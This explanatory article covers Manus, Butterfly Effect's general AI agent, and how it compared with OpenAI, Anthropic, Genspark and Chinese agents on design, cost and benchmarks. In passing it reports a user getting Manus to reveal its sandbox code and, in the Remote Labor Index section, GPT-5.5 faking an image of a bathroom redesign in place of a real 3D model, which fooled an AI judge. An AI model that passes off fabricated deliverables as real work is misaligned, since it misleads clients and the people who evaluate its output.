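# Manus and the general AI agent race of 2025

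## Manus and the agents it competed with

Manus is an AI agent for general computer work. Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, launched it on 6 March 2025. A user types a request, such as a travel plan or an analysis of a company's shares, and Manus does the work on a cloud computer and returns a finished file or web page. The launch drew attention around the world within days, much of it because Butterfly Effect had no frontier model of its own yet was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the strongest models. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, but the Chinese government blocked the deal four months later.

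Some people in the industry concluded from this that a company can lead in agents while renting its models from others. Others drew the opposite lesson, that the model developers will build the same product themselves and take the market, leaving a startup like Butterfly Effect with little more than a few months' head start. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the competing products did in 2025 and how much Manus differed from them.

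### What an agent is, and who supplies the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result, and repeats this until the task is done. A chatbot asked about flights writes advice, whereas an agent opens the airline's site and, if the cheap flight is full, tries another date. In *Introducing Operator*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a looser definition from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "You give them a task and they go off and do it."

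That is too loose to decide which products count. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four conditions in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. The system must work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions for new tasks. In practice they looked for write access to a computer and at least three tool calls (requests by the model to run a search, a program or the like) without the user's help. They left out products built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so the index covers only general agents. Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent both qualified.

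An agent needs a model and a harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A frontier model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains its own models at or near the highest level of capability and usually writes its own harness too. A product-layer startup writes the harness and the application but mostly rents the model, paying for input and output text. Critics call such a company a wrapper. Most agent makers are in this position. Staufer and colleagues found that, among the 30 agents in the survey, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models, while most of the others relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A product-layer startup therefore often rents its most important component from a competitor.

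### Butterfly Effect and the March 2025 launch

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in 2022, after building and selling a business that made tools for WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that put ChatGPT and other companies' models behind one interface. In interviews collected in ChinaTalk's *Manus*, Xiao said that he would not consider training large models without sufficient business scale, and that a perfected "shell" around somebody else's model would still be a big deal. Work on Manus began in October 2024, and the company released it by invitation only on 6 March 2025. *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek* (Cheng, 2025) reported that sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, were asking nearly 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) for an invitation code that same day. ChinaTalk noted that it was unclear whether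 anyone paid that much. The scarcity was at least partly real. Zhang Tao, who led the product side, acknowledged that the team had built its infrastructure only for demonstrations, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025).

The launch video mentioned "several distinct models" but named none. Four days later, a user on X, Jian Liao, asked Manus for the code that ran its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which the agent works, and Manus provided it. He concluded that the agent was Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji Yichao, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, then publicly confirmed that Manus used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet "v1". He said it also used several versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, that Butterfly Effect had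 fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. By "v1" Ji presumably meant the version that Anthropic had replaced in October 2024, so Manus was running on a model that was no longer Anthropic's best. He added that the team was testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone's debating* gives the same account of the models. Neither outlet reported how the work was divided between Claude and Qwen.

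Butterfly Effect had designed Manus for users abroad, and a Chinese version needed other models because Claude was not available in China. On 11 March the company announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models and computing platforms, as TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025) reported. It later shelved the Chinese version.

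### The competing products

Anthropic had shown one of the main capabilities more than four months before Manus appeared. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024), published on 22 October, announced a public beta of computer use, in which Claude looks at a picture of the screen and responds with a cursor movement, a click or typing. Replit, DoorDash and other firms were already trying it on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps. Anthropic warned that it was experimental and that scrolling and dragging still caused trouble. The feature was for programmers, who reached it through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) pointed out that Anthropic hosted no virtual machine, so developers had to send Claude screenshots from their own machines.

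OpenAI brought the same idea to ordinary subscribers with Operator, released on 23 January 2025. Operator used a remote browser and a new model, Computer-Using Agent, that OpenAI had trained to work with buttons, menus and text fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists filling out forms and ordering groceries among its uses. The user watched it work and took over the browser to enter a password or card number. Operator was supposed to ask before it placed an order or sent an email. OpenAI acknowledged that it had difficulty with slideshows and calendars. It was available only to subscribers in the United States to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month.

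Deep Research followed ten days later. It searches and reads websites but does not operate them. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a version of the o3 model that works through hundreds of online sources, along with any files the user uploads, and returns a report with citations after 5 to 30 minutes. It can also run Python code to analyse data and draw graphs. Pro subscribers had up to 100 queries a month. On 25 February, OpenAI extended it to the $20 Plus plan, with 10 queries a month, according to Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025).

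When Manus arrived in March, OpenAI offered research and form-filling in separate products. Genspark, a Palo Alto startup, soon joined Butterfly Effect in offering both in one. It had run an AI search engine, which it gave up for agents in April 2025. Genspark (2025) announced its Super Agent on 2 April with examples that included slides made from a five-hour video and a telephone call, in a synthetic voice, to reserve a restaurant table. Users in Japan had it call their employers to resign for them. Genspark too depended on other companies' models. OpenAI (2025), in a customer story, described nine language models and more than 80 tools and called its own models central to the system, whereas VentureBeat's *How a vibe working approach at Genspark tripled ARR growth* reported that Anthropic's Claude powered it. Both can be true if the system sends each task to whichever model suits it. Super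 Agent was also easier to access than Manus. VentureBeat's *Genspark's Super Agent ups the ante in the general AI agent race* noted that people could start testing it without personal credentials, while Manus still had a waiting list and asked applicants for their social media accounts.

In China the competition came mostly from companies with their own models. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, released AutoGLM Rumination on 31 March 2025. It ran on two of Zhipu's models, GLM-Z1-Air and GLM-4-Air-0414, according to Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*. It was free, while Manus charged up to $199 a month. At launch it was closer to Deep Research than to Manus. It searched the web, analysed what it found and wrote reports, and Zhipu promised a virtual machine within weeks, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI launches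 free AI agent as China's tech race heats up* (2025). By the summer ByteDance had released Coze Space, Baidu had released Xinxiang, and two younger companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had released MiniMax Agent and Kimi-Researcher. All four companies train their own language models. Butterfly Effect, the maker of Manus, stood out among the Chinese entrants because it rented its models and sold its product abroad.

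On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined its Operator and Deep Research products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator could not do deep analysis or write detailed reports, that Deep Research could not click through a website or reach pages behind a login, and that many of the requests people gave Operator suited Deep Research better. ChatGPT agent used one virtual computer with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code, and it could connect to services such as Gmail. It could produce editable slides and spreadsheets. It used a new model from the same family as o3, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

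| Product | Maker | Launch | Model | What the agent can act on | Price or access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | Own (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Any computer that the developer connects | Public beta for developers |
| Operator | OpenAI | 23 January 2025 | Own (Computer-Using Agent) | Websites, in a remote browser | US only, with the $200-a-month Pro plan |
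| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | Own (a version of o3) | Open web and uploaded files, to read; Python | Pro plan, up to 100 queries a month |
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 6 March 2025 | Rented Claude and fine-tuned Qwen | Sandbox with browser, code and files | Invitation only; paid plans later that month, up to $199 |
| AutoGLM Rumination | Zhipu AI | 31 March 2025 | Own (GLM) | Web searches and reports; virtual machine to follow | Free preview |
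| Super Agent | Genspark | 2 April 2025 | Mostly rented, nine models | More than 80 tools, including telephone calls | Open for testing without personal credentials |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | Own (o3 family) | Virtual computer with browsers, terminal and connected apps | 40 messages a month on the $20 plan, 400 on the $200 plan |

The prices are hard to compare because the companies sold different units. OpenAI sold a subscription that included a limited number of queries or messages along with the rest of ChatGPT, while Butterfly Effect sold credits. *Manus at $90M/year*, Asplund's profile from later in 2025, gives 19,900 credits for the $199 plan and 200 to 900 credits for a typical task, or roughly $2 to $9 a task. A subscriber who used all 100 Deep Research queries in the first month paid $2 for each.

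### One request in three products

Suppose a small firm has twenty applications for one job, each with a CV attached, and wants a spreadsheet that compares the candidates.

With Deep Research at launch, the user uploads the CVs and asks for a comparison. The model reads them, perhaps looks up an applicant's published work on the open web, and after some minutes posts a report with its sources in the chat. This may well be the best analysis of the three. But Deep Research produces only a report, so somebody at the firm still has to turn it into a spreadsheet. It also cannot fetch applications that are behind a password on a recruitment site.

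Operator can reach that site once the user has taken over the browser and logged in. It can then open the applications one after another and type what it finds into an online spreadsheet, but it could easily make mistakes in twenty rows of names, dates and qualifications. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model was not precise at editing text and succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at a formatting task in an unfamiliar web editor. OpenAI had also trained Operator to decline high-stakes decisions, and gave a decision on a job application as an example. Operator would therefore probably agree to copy facts out of CVs, but might refuse to rank the candidates.

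Butterfly Effect had picked almost exactly this job for Manus's launch video. *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025) describes how the team sent a compressed file with ten CVs, and Manus reviewed them, ranked the candidates with an assessment of each, and produced an Excel spreadsheet. Because its sandbox puts the browser, the files and the means to run code on one virtual computer, Manus can unpack an archive, check a detail online and write the results into a file without the user having to move anything between programs. The user can leave it alone or add instructions along the way. A tester at the United Nations University (UNU) asked for a critical analysis of Meta's Llama 4 model, watched a to-do list update itself on the screen, went for coffee, and found a detailed report about fifteen minutes later.

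Companies choose launch videos to flatter their products, so a film of Manus handling ten CVs doesn't show how it would handle twenty in an office. MIT Technology Review's reporter, whose test is reprinted in Globeistan's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus*, ran into crashes and overloaded servers but also called Manus highly intuitive. ETCentric's *Startup Claims AI Agent Manus Is an Autonomy Breakthrough* (2025) pointed out that other agents already used specialised sub-agents and ran in the background. Manus was new in combining these features in a product that people without programming skills could use. Asplund calls it the first consumer product to do so, and OpenAI did not offer the same combination until July.

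## Two views on whether an agent company needs its own model

At the start of the Manus project, Butterfly Effect could either train an open model to work as an agent or build a harness around the best models that other companies sold. It could have trained a model, since its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had worked on language models for more than a decade. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) explains why it built the harness.

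At his previous startup, Ji had trained models from scratch to extract facts from text and to search by meaning. Each round of training and evaluation took weeks, although the models were tiny by today's standards. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do new tasks from instructions and examples in its input, and Ji's own models "became irrelevant overnight". He compared progress in models to a rising tide and wanted Manus to be "the boat, not the pillar stuck to the seabed". With rented models, Butterfly Effect could ship improvements "in hours instead of weeks", and Manus would get better whenever a supplier released a better model.

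In an October 2025 talk (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*), Ji gave another reason for a startup not to train its own model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best with a fixed set of actions and a reward that fits the current product. But products change. Manus had a small, fixed set of tools until the arrival of MCP, a standard for connecting outside tools to a model, and then users could extend the set without limit. A startup that trains a model to handle any tool is building a general model, which the model developers are already doing.

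### How the harness keeps the model on task

Like other agents, Manus works in a loop. The user's request goes into the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The model chooses one action from a list of tools, such as opening a web page. The harness carries out the action in the sandbox, then adds the action and its result, such as the text of the page, to the end of the context. The model reads the whole context again to choose the next action. According to Ji, an average task took about 50 tool calls, and the model read about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every one it wrote.

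Context engineering means deciding what the model reads at each step. The team went through a lot of trial and error and had rebuilt the harness four times by July 2025. Ji's most important measure was how often the system could reuse earlier computation. When a model reads text, it computes intermediate results for each token. A provider can cache these results and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Each result depends on everything before it, so changing one token makes the cache unusable from that point on. Manus therefore keeps the start of the context stable and only adds to the end. Ji warns against the common mistake of putting the time, to the second, at the top of the instructions, which makes the cache useless.

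The same problem arises with tools, because their descriptions sit near the front of the context. If the harness removes a tool halfway through a task, it loses the cache, and the model gets confused by earlier steps that used a tool whose description is gone. Manus instead leaves the descriptions in place and masks the tools. A model writes by scoring every possible next token, and the harness can rule some of them out. All the browser tools have names starting with "browser_", so the harness can write that prefix itself and limit the model's choice to those tools.

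Web pages and PDFs can quickly fill the context. Manus leaves only their web address or file path there, so the model can read them again if it needs to. Ji argues that any permanent deletion is risky because nobody can tell which result will matter ten steps later.

Models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text, so Manus also kept a to-do list in a file and rewrote it as the work progressed. This put the goals back at the end of the context. Manus left failed actions and error messages in the context too, because Ji found that this made the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

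Ji gives an example similar to the hiring task described earlier. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 CVs, it often repeated similar actions because the context was full of them, and sometimes it made things up. The team responded by slightly varying the wording and format of entries in the context. A later feature, Wide Research, gives each part of a job to a separate copy of Manus with its own context. The main agent decides in advance which fields every copy must return, so the results fit into one spreadsheet.

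### What caching saves

Ji gives prices for Claude Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens without caching and $0.30 with it. The effect on a whole task depends on how fast the context grows. Assume, for illustration, that a task takes 50 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens, and adds 2,000 tokens with each call. Only the number of calls and the prices are Ji's. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. In total the model reads

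50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000 tokens.

Only 108,000 of these are new. The rest is text that the model has already read at least once.

| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 108,000 | $0.324 | $0.324 |
| Text read before | 2,842,000 | $8.526 | $0.853 |
| Total | 2,950,000 | $8.850 | $1.177 |

Caching cuts the input cost from about $8.85 to $1.18, before charges for output and for writing to the cache. On Asplund's figures, users paid roughly $2 to $9 for a typical task, so without caching, the input alone for a task like this one could have cost as much as the user paid. Long tasks are also disproportionately expensive. Doubling the calls from 50 to 100 would multiply the tokens read by 3.7, to 10.9 million.

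Caching also explains why Butterfly Effect moved further towards renting models. Ji said in the webinar that by October Manus no longer used Qwen or any other open-source model because of cost. Sharing a cache across many servers is hard with open-source software, while the large developers already had the infrastructure, so a leading commercial model could cost Manus less than a free one. Renting also let the company mix suppliers. Ji preferred Claude for coding, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for mathematics.

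### The case for training the model

OpenAI instead trained its own models to work as agents. Its system card for Deep Research describes new sets of browsing tasks, some with known answers and others open-ended, with criteria for a good response. The model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and use Python through reinforcement learning on these tasks, with another model grading its responses. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, it also learned to plan a series of steps and backtrack when necessary. Ji's team was trying to support some of these skills with to-do lists and by leaving errors visible to the model.

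Josh Tobin, one of the leaders of Deep Research, had tried building agents by hand at a startup. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview with him and his colleague Isa Fulford, he described the usual method, in which a programmer lays out the steps and a language model makes the decision at some of them. He said this produced prototypes quickly but soon broke down in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation and the models had never been trained to make those particular decisions. As he put it, "you get what you optimize for". Fulford still thought the method made sense for predictable work, and Tobin advised keeping hard rules, such as a ban on touching a certain database, outside the model.

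OpenAI trained Operator in two ways, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). Supervised learning, in which a model learns from worked examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to the unexpected. In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on the stronger o3. But OpenAI said in an addendum to the o3 system card (2025) that the version it sold to other developers would stay on GPT-4o, so a company renting that version would have been competing with a product that ran on a better model.

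The system card also contains some evidence that the harness matters. In a test of creating a Bitcoin wallet, Operator succeeded 10% of the time and plain GPT-4o 86%, although OpenAI had built Operator on GPT-4o. Operator had to use a screen and a cursor, and it misread long strings of characters that it could have copied and pasted. GPT-4o presumably used text commands. If so, better tools made up for its lack of special training, at least on this task.

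The clearest measurement of what training adds comes from Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese rivals. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. Moonshot rewarded correct final answers and favoured short routes to them. In a successful attempt with T steps, the reward for step i was r × γ^(T−i), where r is the reward for the answer and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, the reward for the first step would be 0.39r in a ten-step attempt but only 0.14r in a twenty-step one.

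Moonshot criticizes hand-built workflows for being tied to particular models and needing frequent manual updates. But its own agent, Kimi-Researcher, also had a harness, which discarded unneeded documents so that the agent could continue for more than 50 rounds. Without it, a simple agent could run out of context within 10. Moonshot also did not compare its agent with systems that combine several frontier models, such as Manus. The result therefore shows that training greatly improves a given model, but not that a company should train its own model instead of renting a stronger one.

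Alexander Doria's *The Model is the Product* (2025) draws a commercial conclusion from the technical argument. Doria, who works at the model-training company Pleias, argues that falling token prices will push model developers into selling applications. Doria also expects training to absorb the complexity that startups now handle in software, so that most of the value goes to whoever trains the model. Successful wrappers, or products built on another company's model, must then choose between "training or being trained on", because they test the market for the model developers and everything they generate passes through those developers' models.

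Doria's essay overstates some of its claims. Doria writes that Deep Research searches without any external calls, but Fulford says that it uses browsing and Python tools. Doria also dismisses most startups' agents as workflows, in which the programmer fixes the path in advance, but in Manus the model chooses each action. The essay gives no evidence that developers train on their customers' data. The point about who benefits from better training does not depend on these claims, and it is harder to answer. Anthropic can train Claude inside its own coding product, Claude Code, with the exact tools the product uses. Ji said in the webinar that his team avoided giving its tools the same names as a developer's internal ones, in case the model confused the two.

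### What Ji's team took out

By October 2025 the team had rebuilt Manus five times since its launch. Ji said the biggest improvements had all come from simplifying it and "trusting the model a little more". One simplification was to replace the to-do list with a separate planning agent. In March or April, updates to the list had made up perhaps a third of the actions in some tasks. On the assumptions of the cost example, cutting 50 calls to 33 would reduce the cached input cost from $1.18 to about $0.62, excluding the cost of the planner. The team had also reduced the number of tools, so that the model chose among 10 to 20 basic functions and did everything else through the sandbox's command line.

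Ji had a test for whether a harness would last. The team kept the harness fixed and replaced a weaker model with a stronger one. If the results improved a lot, the design was likely to benefit from future models too. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), which summarises the webinar, concludes that a harness that grows more complicated as models improve is probably over-engineered.

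These remarks mostly support the view that the model matters more than the harness. If removing parts of the harness makes an agent better, those parts were compensating for weaknesses that training has since reduced. The remarks also imply that the harness is a poor long-term defence against a competitor with the same model. They do not show that Butterfly Effect should have trained its own model, since it got the improvement by renting one.

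### The "wrapper" criticism and the copies

In the first week, one critic, a Shanghai industry expert, told Wu Yangyu of Jiemian News (2025) that the technical barrier was not particularly high and that similar ideas went back to Auto-GPT, an open-source agent from 2023. Liang, Xiang and colleagues, who are members of the open-source agent project MetaGPT, say in *OpenManus* that they launched a prototype of a free version of Manus within three hours. They call it a simple implementation, and they already had experience building agents, so three hours is not a fair estimate of what it took to make Manus. Still, the basic loop was clearly easy to reproduce.

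Turning a copy of Manus into a product was harder than making the copy. OpenManus collected about 56,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, but GitStar's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus* found little evidence of adoption. One early tester of Manus told Wu that the technology was not especially new "but the way it's put together is flawless". *Behind Manus's Wild Popularity* likewise says that a clone is fairly easy to make, apart from the finer points of product design, and that data is a more lasting advantage than tools.

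Xiao Hong, the founder, had also been counting on private data from his company's browser extension to set it apart, according to an interview reported by ChinaTalk. Manus gave the company more data by asking users to rate every completed task from one to five stars. Ji found that models with high scores on a public test were not necessarily the ones users liked. Many users also corrected the same mistakes, such as the wrong font in charts with Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. The makers of OpenManus had no comparable feedback, but OpenAI had it from far more users, so data is a much better defence against copies than against the model developers.

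The same goes for execution. Manus's team claimed a three-month head start, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a little over four months after Manus. *The Cognitive Edge Behind Manus and Cursor* (2026) defends the company by arguing that its design choices were ahead of the industry. Manus's agents kept their full range of abilities and divided the work by task, while MetaGPT gave its agents job titles such as product manager and engineer. By 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents also divided work by function, without job titles. This suggests that the team had good judgment, but it also means that the largest competitors ended up with much the same design.

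The essay's other example, the coding startup Cursor, complicates the case for renting. Cursor decided that outside models were too slow and expensive for programmers who wait for each response, so it trained its own, starting from open models. The writer found the first version about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on roughly 90% of everyday coding tasks, and several times faster. The essay explains the difference by saying that a general agent's harness makes up for differences between models. This is hard to reconcile with Ji's test, by which a harness should gain a lot from a better model. Ji's point about tools is a better explanation, because a coding agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs commands, which makes a stable target for training, whereas users of a general agent may connect almost anything.

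### The two disputed points

The technical dispute is whether the harness or the model contributes more to an agent's results. Ji's strategy can succeed even if the model matters more, as long as a rented model in a good harness can match one its developer trained for the job. Training results like Moonshot's do not test this, because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Useful comparisons run the same model in different harnesses, or different models in the same harness, on the same tasks.

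The commercial dispute is about who keeps the customers and the profit. A startup could keep its customers with an ordinary harness if they like the product, but even an excellent harness could be copied by a model supplier that then takes them. A startup that keeps its customers may still have to pay its model supplier most of its revenue.

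## What tests of the agents showed

When Butterfly Effect launched Manus, it claimed that the agent had beaten OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a public test for general assistants. If true, this would support Ji's strategy, because Manus ran on other companies' models while OpenAI had trained a model specifically for Deep Research.

### GAIA and the launch claim

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer. Each question has one short answer, and a program checks whether the response matches it almost exactly. People got 92% right, and GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%.

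The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 has no limit on steps or tools. One of its questions starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the one who looks smaller, find the other members of that astronaut's training group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

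*Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* (Johnivan, 2025) reported Manus's scores on launch day. The table compares them with the results OpenAI had published a month earlier.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 67.9% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 63.6% |
| Deep Research, one attempt | 74.3% | 69.1% | 47.6% | 67.4% |
| Manus, one attempt | 86.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% | 73.4% |
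| Deep Research, 64 attempts combined | 78.7% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 72.6% |

Each company tested its own product. The scores on Manus's launch page are for single attempts by the version that customers used, and no outside tester is named there. Manus led at every level on single attempts, but by only one percentage point at level 2. When OpenAI combined 64 attempts at each question, Deep Research beat Manus at levels 2 and 3, so extra computing could make up for the difference at those levels.

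The gaps are also small when counted in questions. GAIA's public set has 165 questions, with 53 at level 1, 86 at level 2 and 26 at level 3. OpenAI's overall score matches the average of its level scores weighted by these numbers, so OpenAI evidently used the public set. If Butterfly Effect did too, Manus led by six or seven questions at level 1, less than one at level 2, and two or three at level 3.

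OpenAI also found that answers to the public set had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites so that Deep Research could not look them up. Manus's launch page mentions no such precaution. An outside tester would have had to check whether Manus copied answers, since the omission alone doesn't show that it did.

Other companies soon passed Manus's score. Genspark reached 75.4% overall and 58.8% at level 3, according to Dupple's *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026*, an article about another rival. Steel.dev, which collects agents' scores, lists later systems at about 87% and Manus at 86.5%, but the Manus figure is its level 1 score, not its overall score. Two of the later systems combined models from several companies, as Manus does. One used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro along with its maker's own model.

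GAIA leaves out much of what Butterfly Effect was selling. Mialon and colleagues grade only the final answer, not how the agent reached it. All the questions are in English, and none requires an agent to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. An agent could therefore do well on GAIA and still produce a poor spreadsheet. The score also does not cover the crashes and overloaded servers that MIT Technology Review's reporter ran into that March.

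### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could produce finished work. The team, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animated videos, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and together the projects were worth $143,991.

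Each agent received the client's brief and the input files, and had to deliver the work without asking questions. For each project, three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's version and voted on whether to accept it. The work had to be at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would take it as the commissioned work. The researchers rechecked every success. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

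| Agent | Harness | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Its own | 2.5% | 6 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | OpenHands | 2.1% | 5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scale AI's | 2.1% | 5 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 1.7% | 4 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | Its own | 1.3% | 3 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 0.8% | 2 | 411 |

Manus came first, but it completed only one more project than Grok 4 or Sonnet 4.5, so a single borderline decision could have removed its lead.

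The Elo scores make use of the failed projects too. Evaluators looked at two agents' attempts at the same project and chose the one closer to acceptable, or the better one if both were acceptable. The researchers turned these choices into a scale with the professionals at 1,000. If one agent scores d points more than another, the chance that evaluators prefer its work is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Manus scored 41 points higher than Grok 4, which gives it about a 56% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Its lead is clearer in these scores than in the number of completed projects, but it is still modest, and the typical pair of agents was compared on only about 25 projects. Manus scored 491 points lower than the professionals, which means odds of about 17 to 1 against it.

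The comparison with ChatGPT agent is the most useful for the dispute about harnesses and models, because both agents ran as finished products in their makers' own harnesses. Manus completed six projects and ChatGPT agent completed three. Manus's Elo score implies that evaluators would prefer its work to ChatGPT agent's about 58% of the time. On this evidence, a company that rented its models could at least match OpenAI's agent in 2025.

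Manus's lead over the newer models is harder to interpret. Manus produced most of its work in June 2025, before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out, so it was probably running on older models than some of those it beat, which suggests that it had a good harness. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 ran in general-purpose harnesses, either Scale AI's or the open-source OpenHands, not in the ones their developers sold. GPT-5 completed four projects in OpenHands and only two in Scale AI's harness, so Manus may have led partly because its competitors had poor harnesses.

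The low rates are also weak evidence of how often Manus satisfied its own customers. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing work because AI could already do much of it, along with any project that required talking to the client. The remaining projects included a lot of design, audio and video work, which is harder than the research report or table of job applicants a customer might want from Manus. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

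### The scores in 2026

On the updated leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original Manus and version 1.5 both scored 2.5%. Manus 1.6 Max scored 2.92%, or seven projects, a much slower improvement than that of Anthropic's models.

| Agent | Harness | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.6 Max | Its own | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
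| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's Codex | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's Claude Code | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure is based on only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

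As a comparison of products, the table is largely a victory for the model developers, but the testers changed much more than the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the testers used the developers' own coding harnesses in July, with an added tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The earlier limit was $30, and the AI deliverables in the original study cost an average of $2.34 to make.

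The testers also added a second agent as a critic. When the first agent finished a project, the critic compared the files with the brief and listed the faults. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The center found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Manus 1.6 Max had neither the larger budget nor the critic, so these scores don't show how much of its deficit came from its models.

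The best evidence about models is a comparison within the July tests, where Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. It had three times the budget, but the center had set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them, so most of the difference probably came from the model.

Human judges were still necessary. The center tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score human judges gave. For example, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the file.

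### Separating the harness from the model

To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, a tester would run every model in every harness with the same tasks, software and spending limit. Each combination would get several attempts, because agents' results vary, and the judges would not know which combination had produced the work. For Manus, the most informative comparison would run the same version of Claude in Manus's harness and in Claude Code, then repeat this with a model from another developer. If Manus's harness did better with both models, Butterfly Effect would have an advantage of its own. If Claude did much better in Claude Code, that would support the developers' approach of designing the model and harness together.

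Researchers have run smaller versions of this experiment without Manus. *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, lists results for the same models in two harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identifies these as its own HAL Generalist Agent and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The table shows the score and total cost for two of the models.

| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
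|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% ($74) | 50.3% ($110) |

Claude is 14.5 points better than GPT-4.1 in one harness and 14.5 points worse in the other. Claude's two runs cost nearly the same, so spending doesn't explain the difference between its scores. These are single runs, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance. They also show that how much a harness contributes depends on which model is in it.

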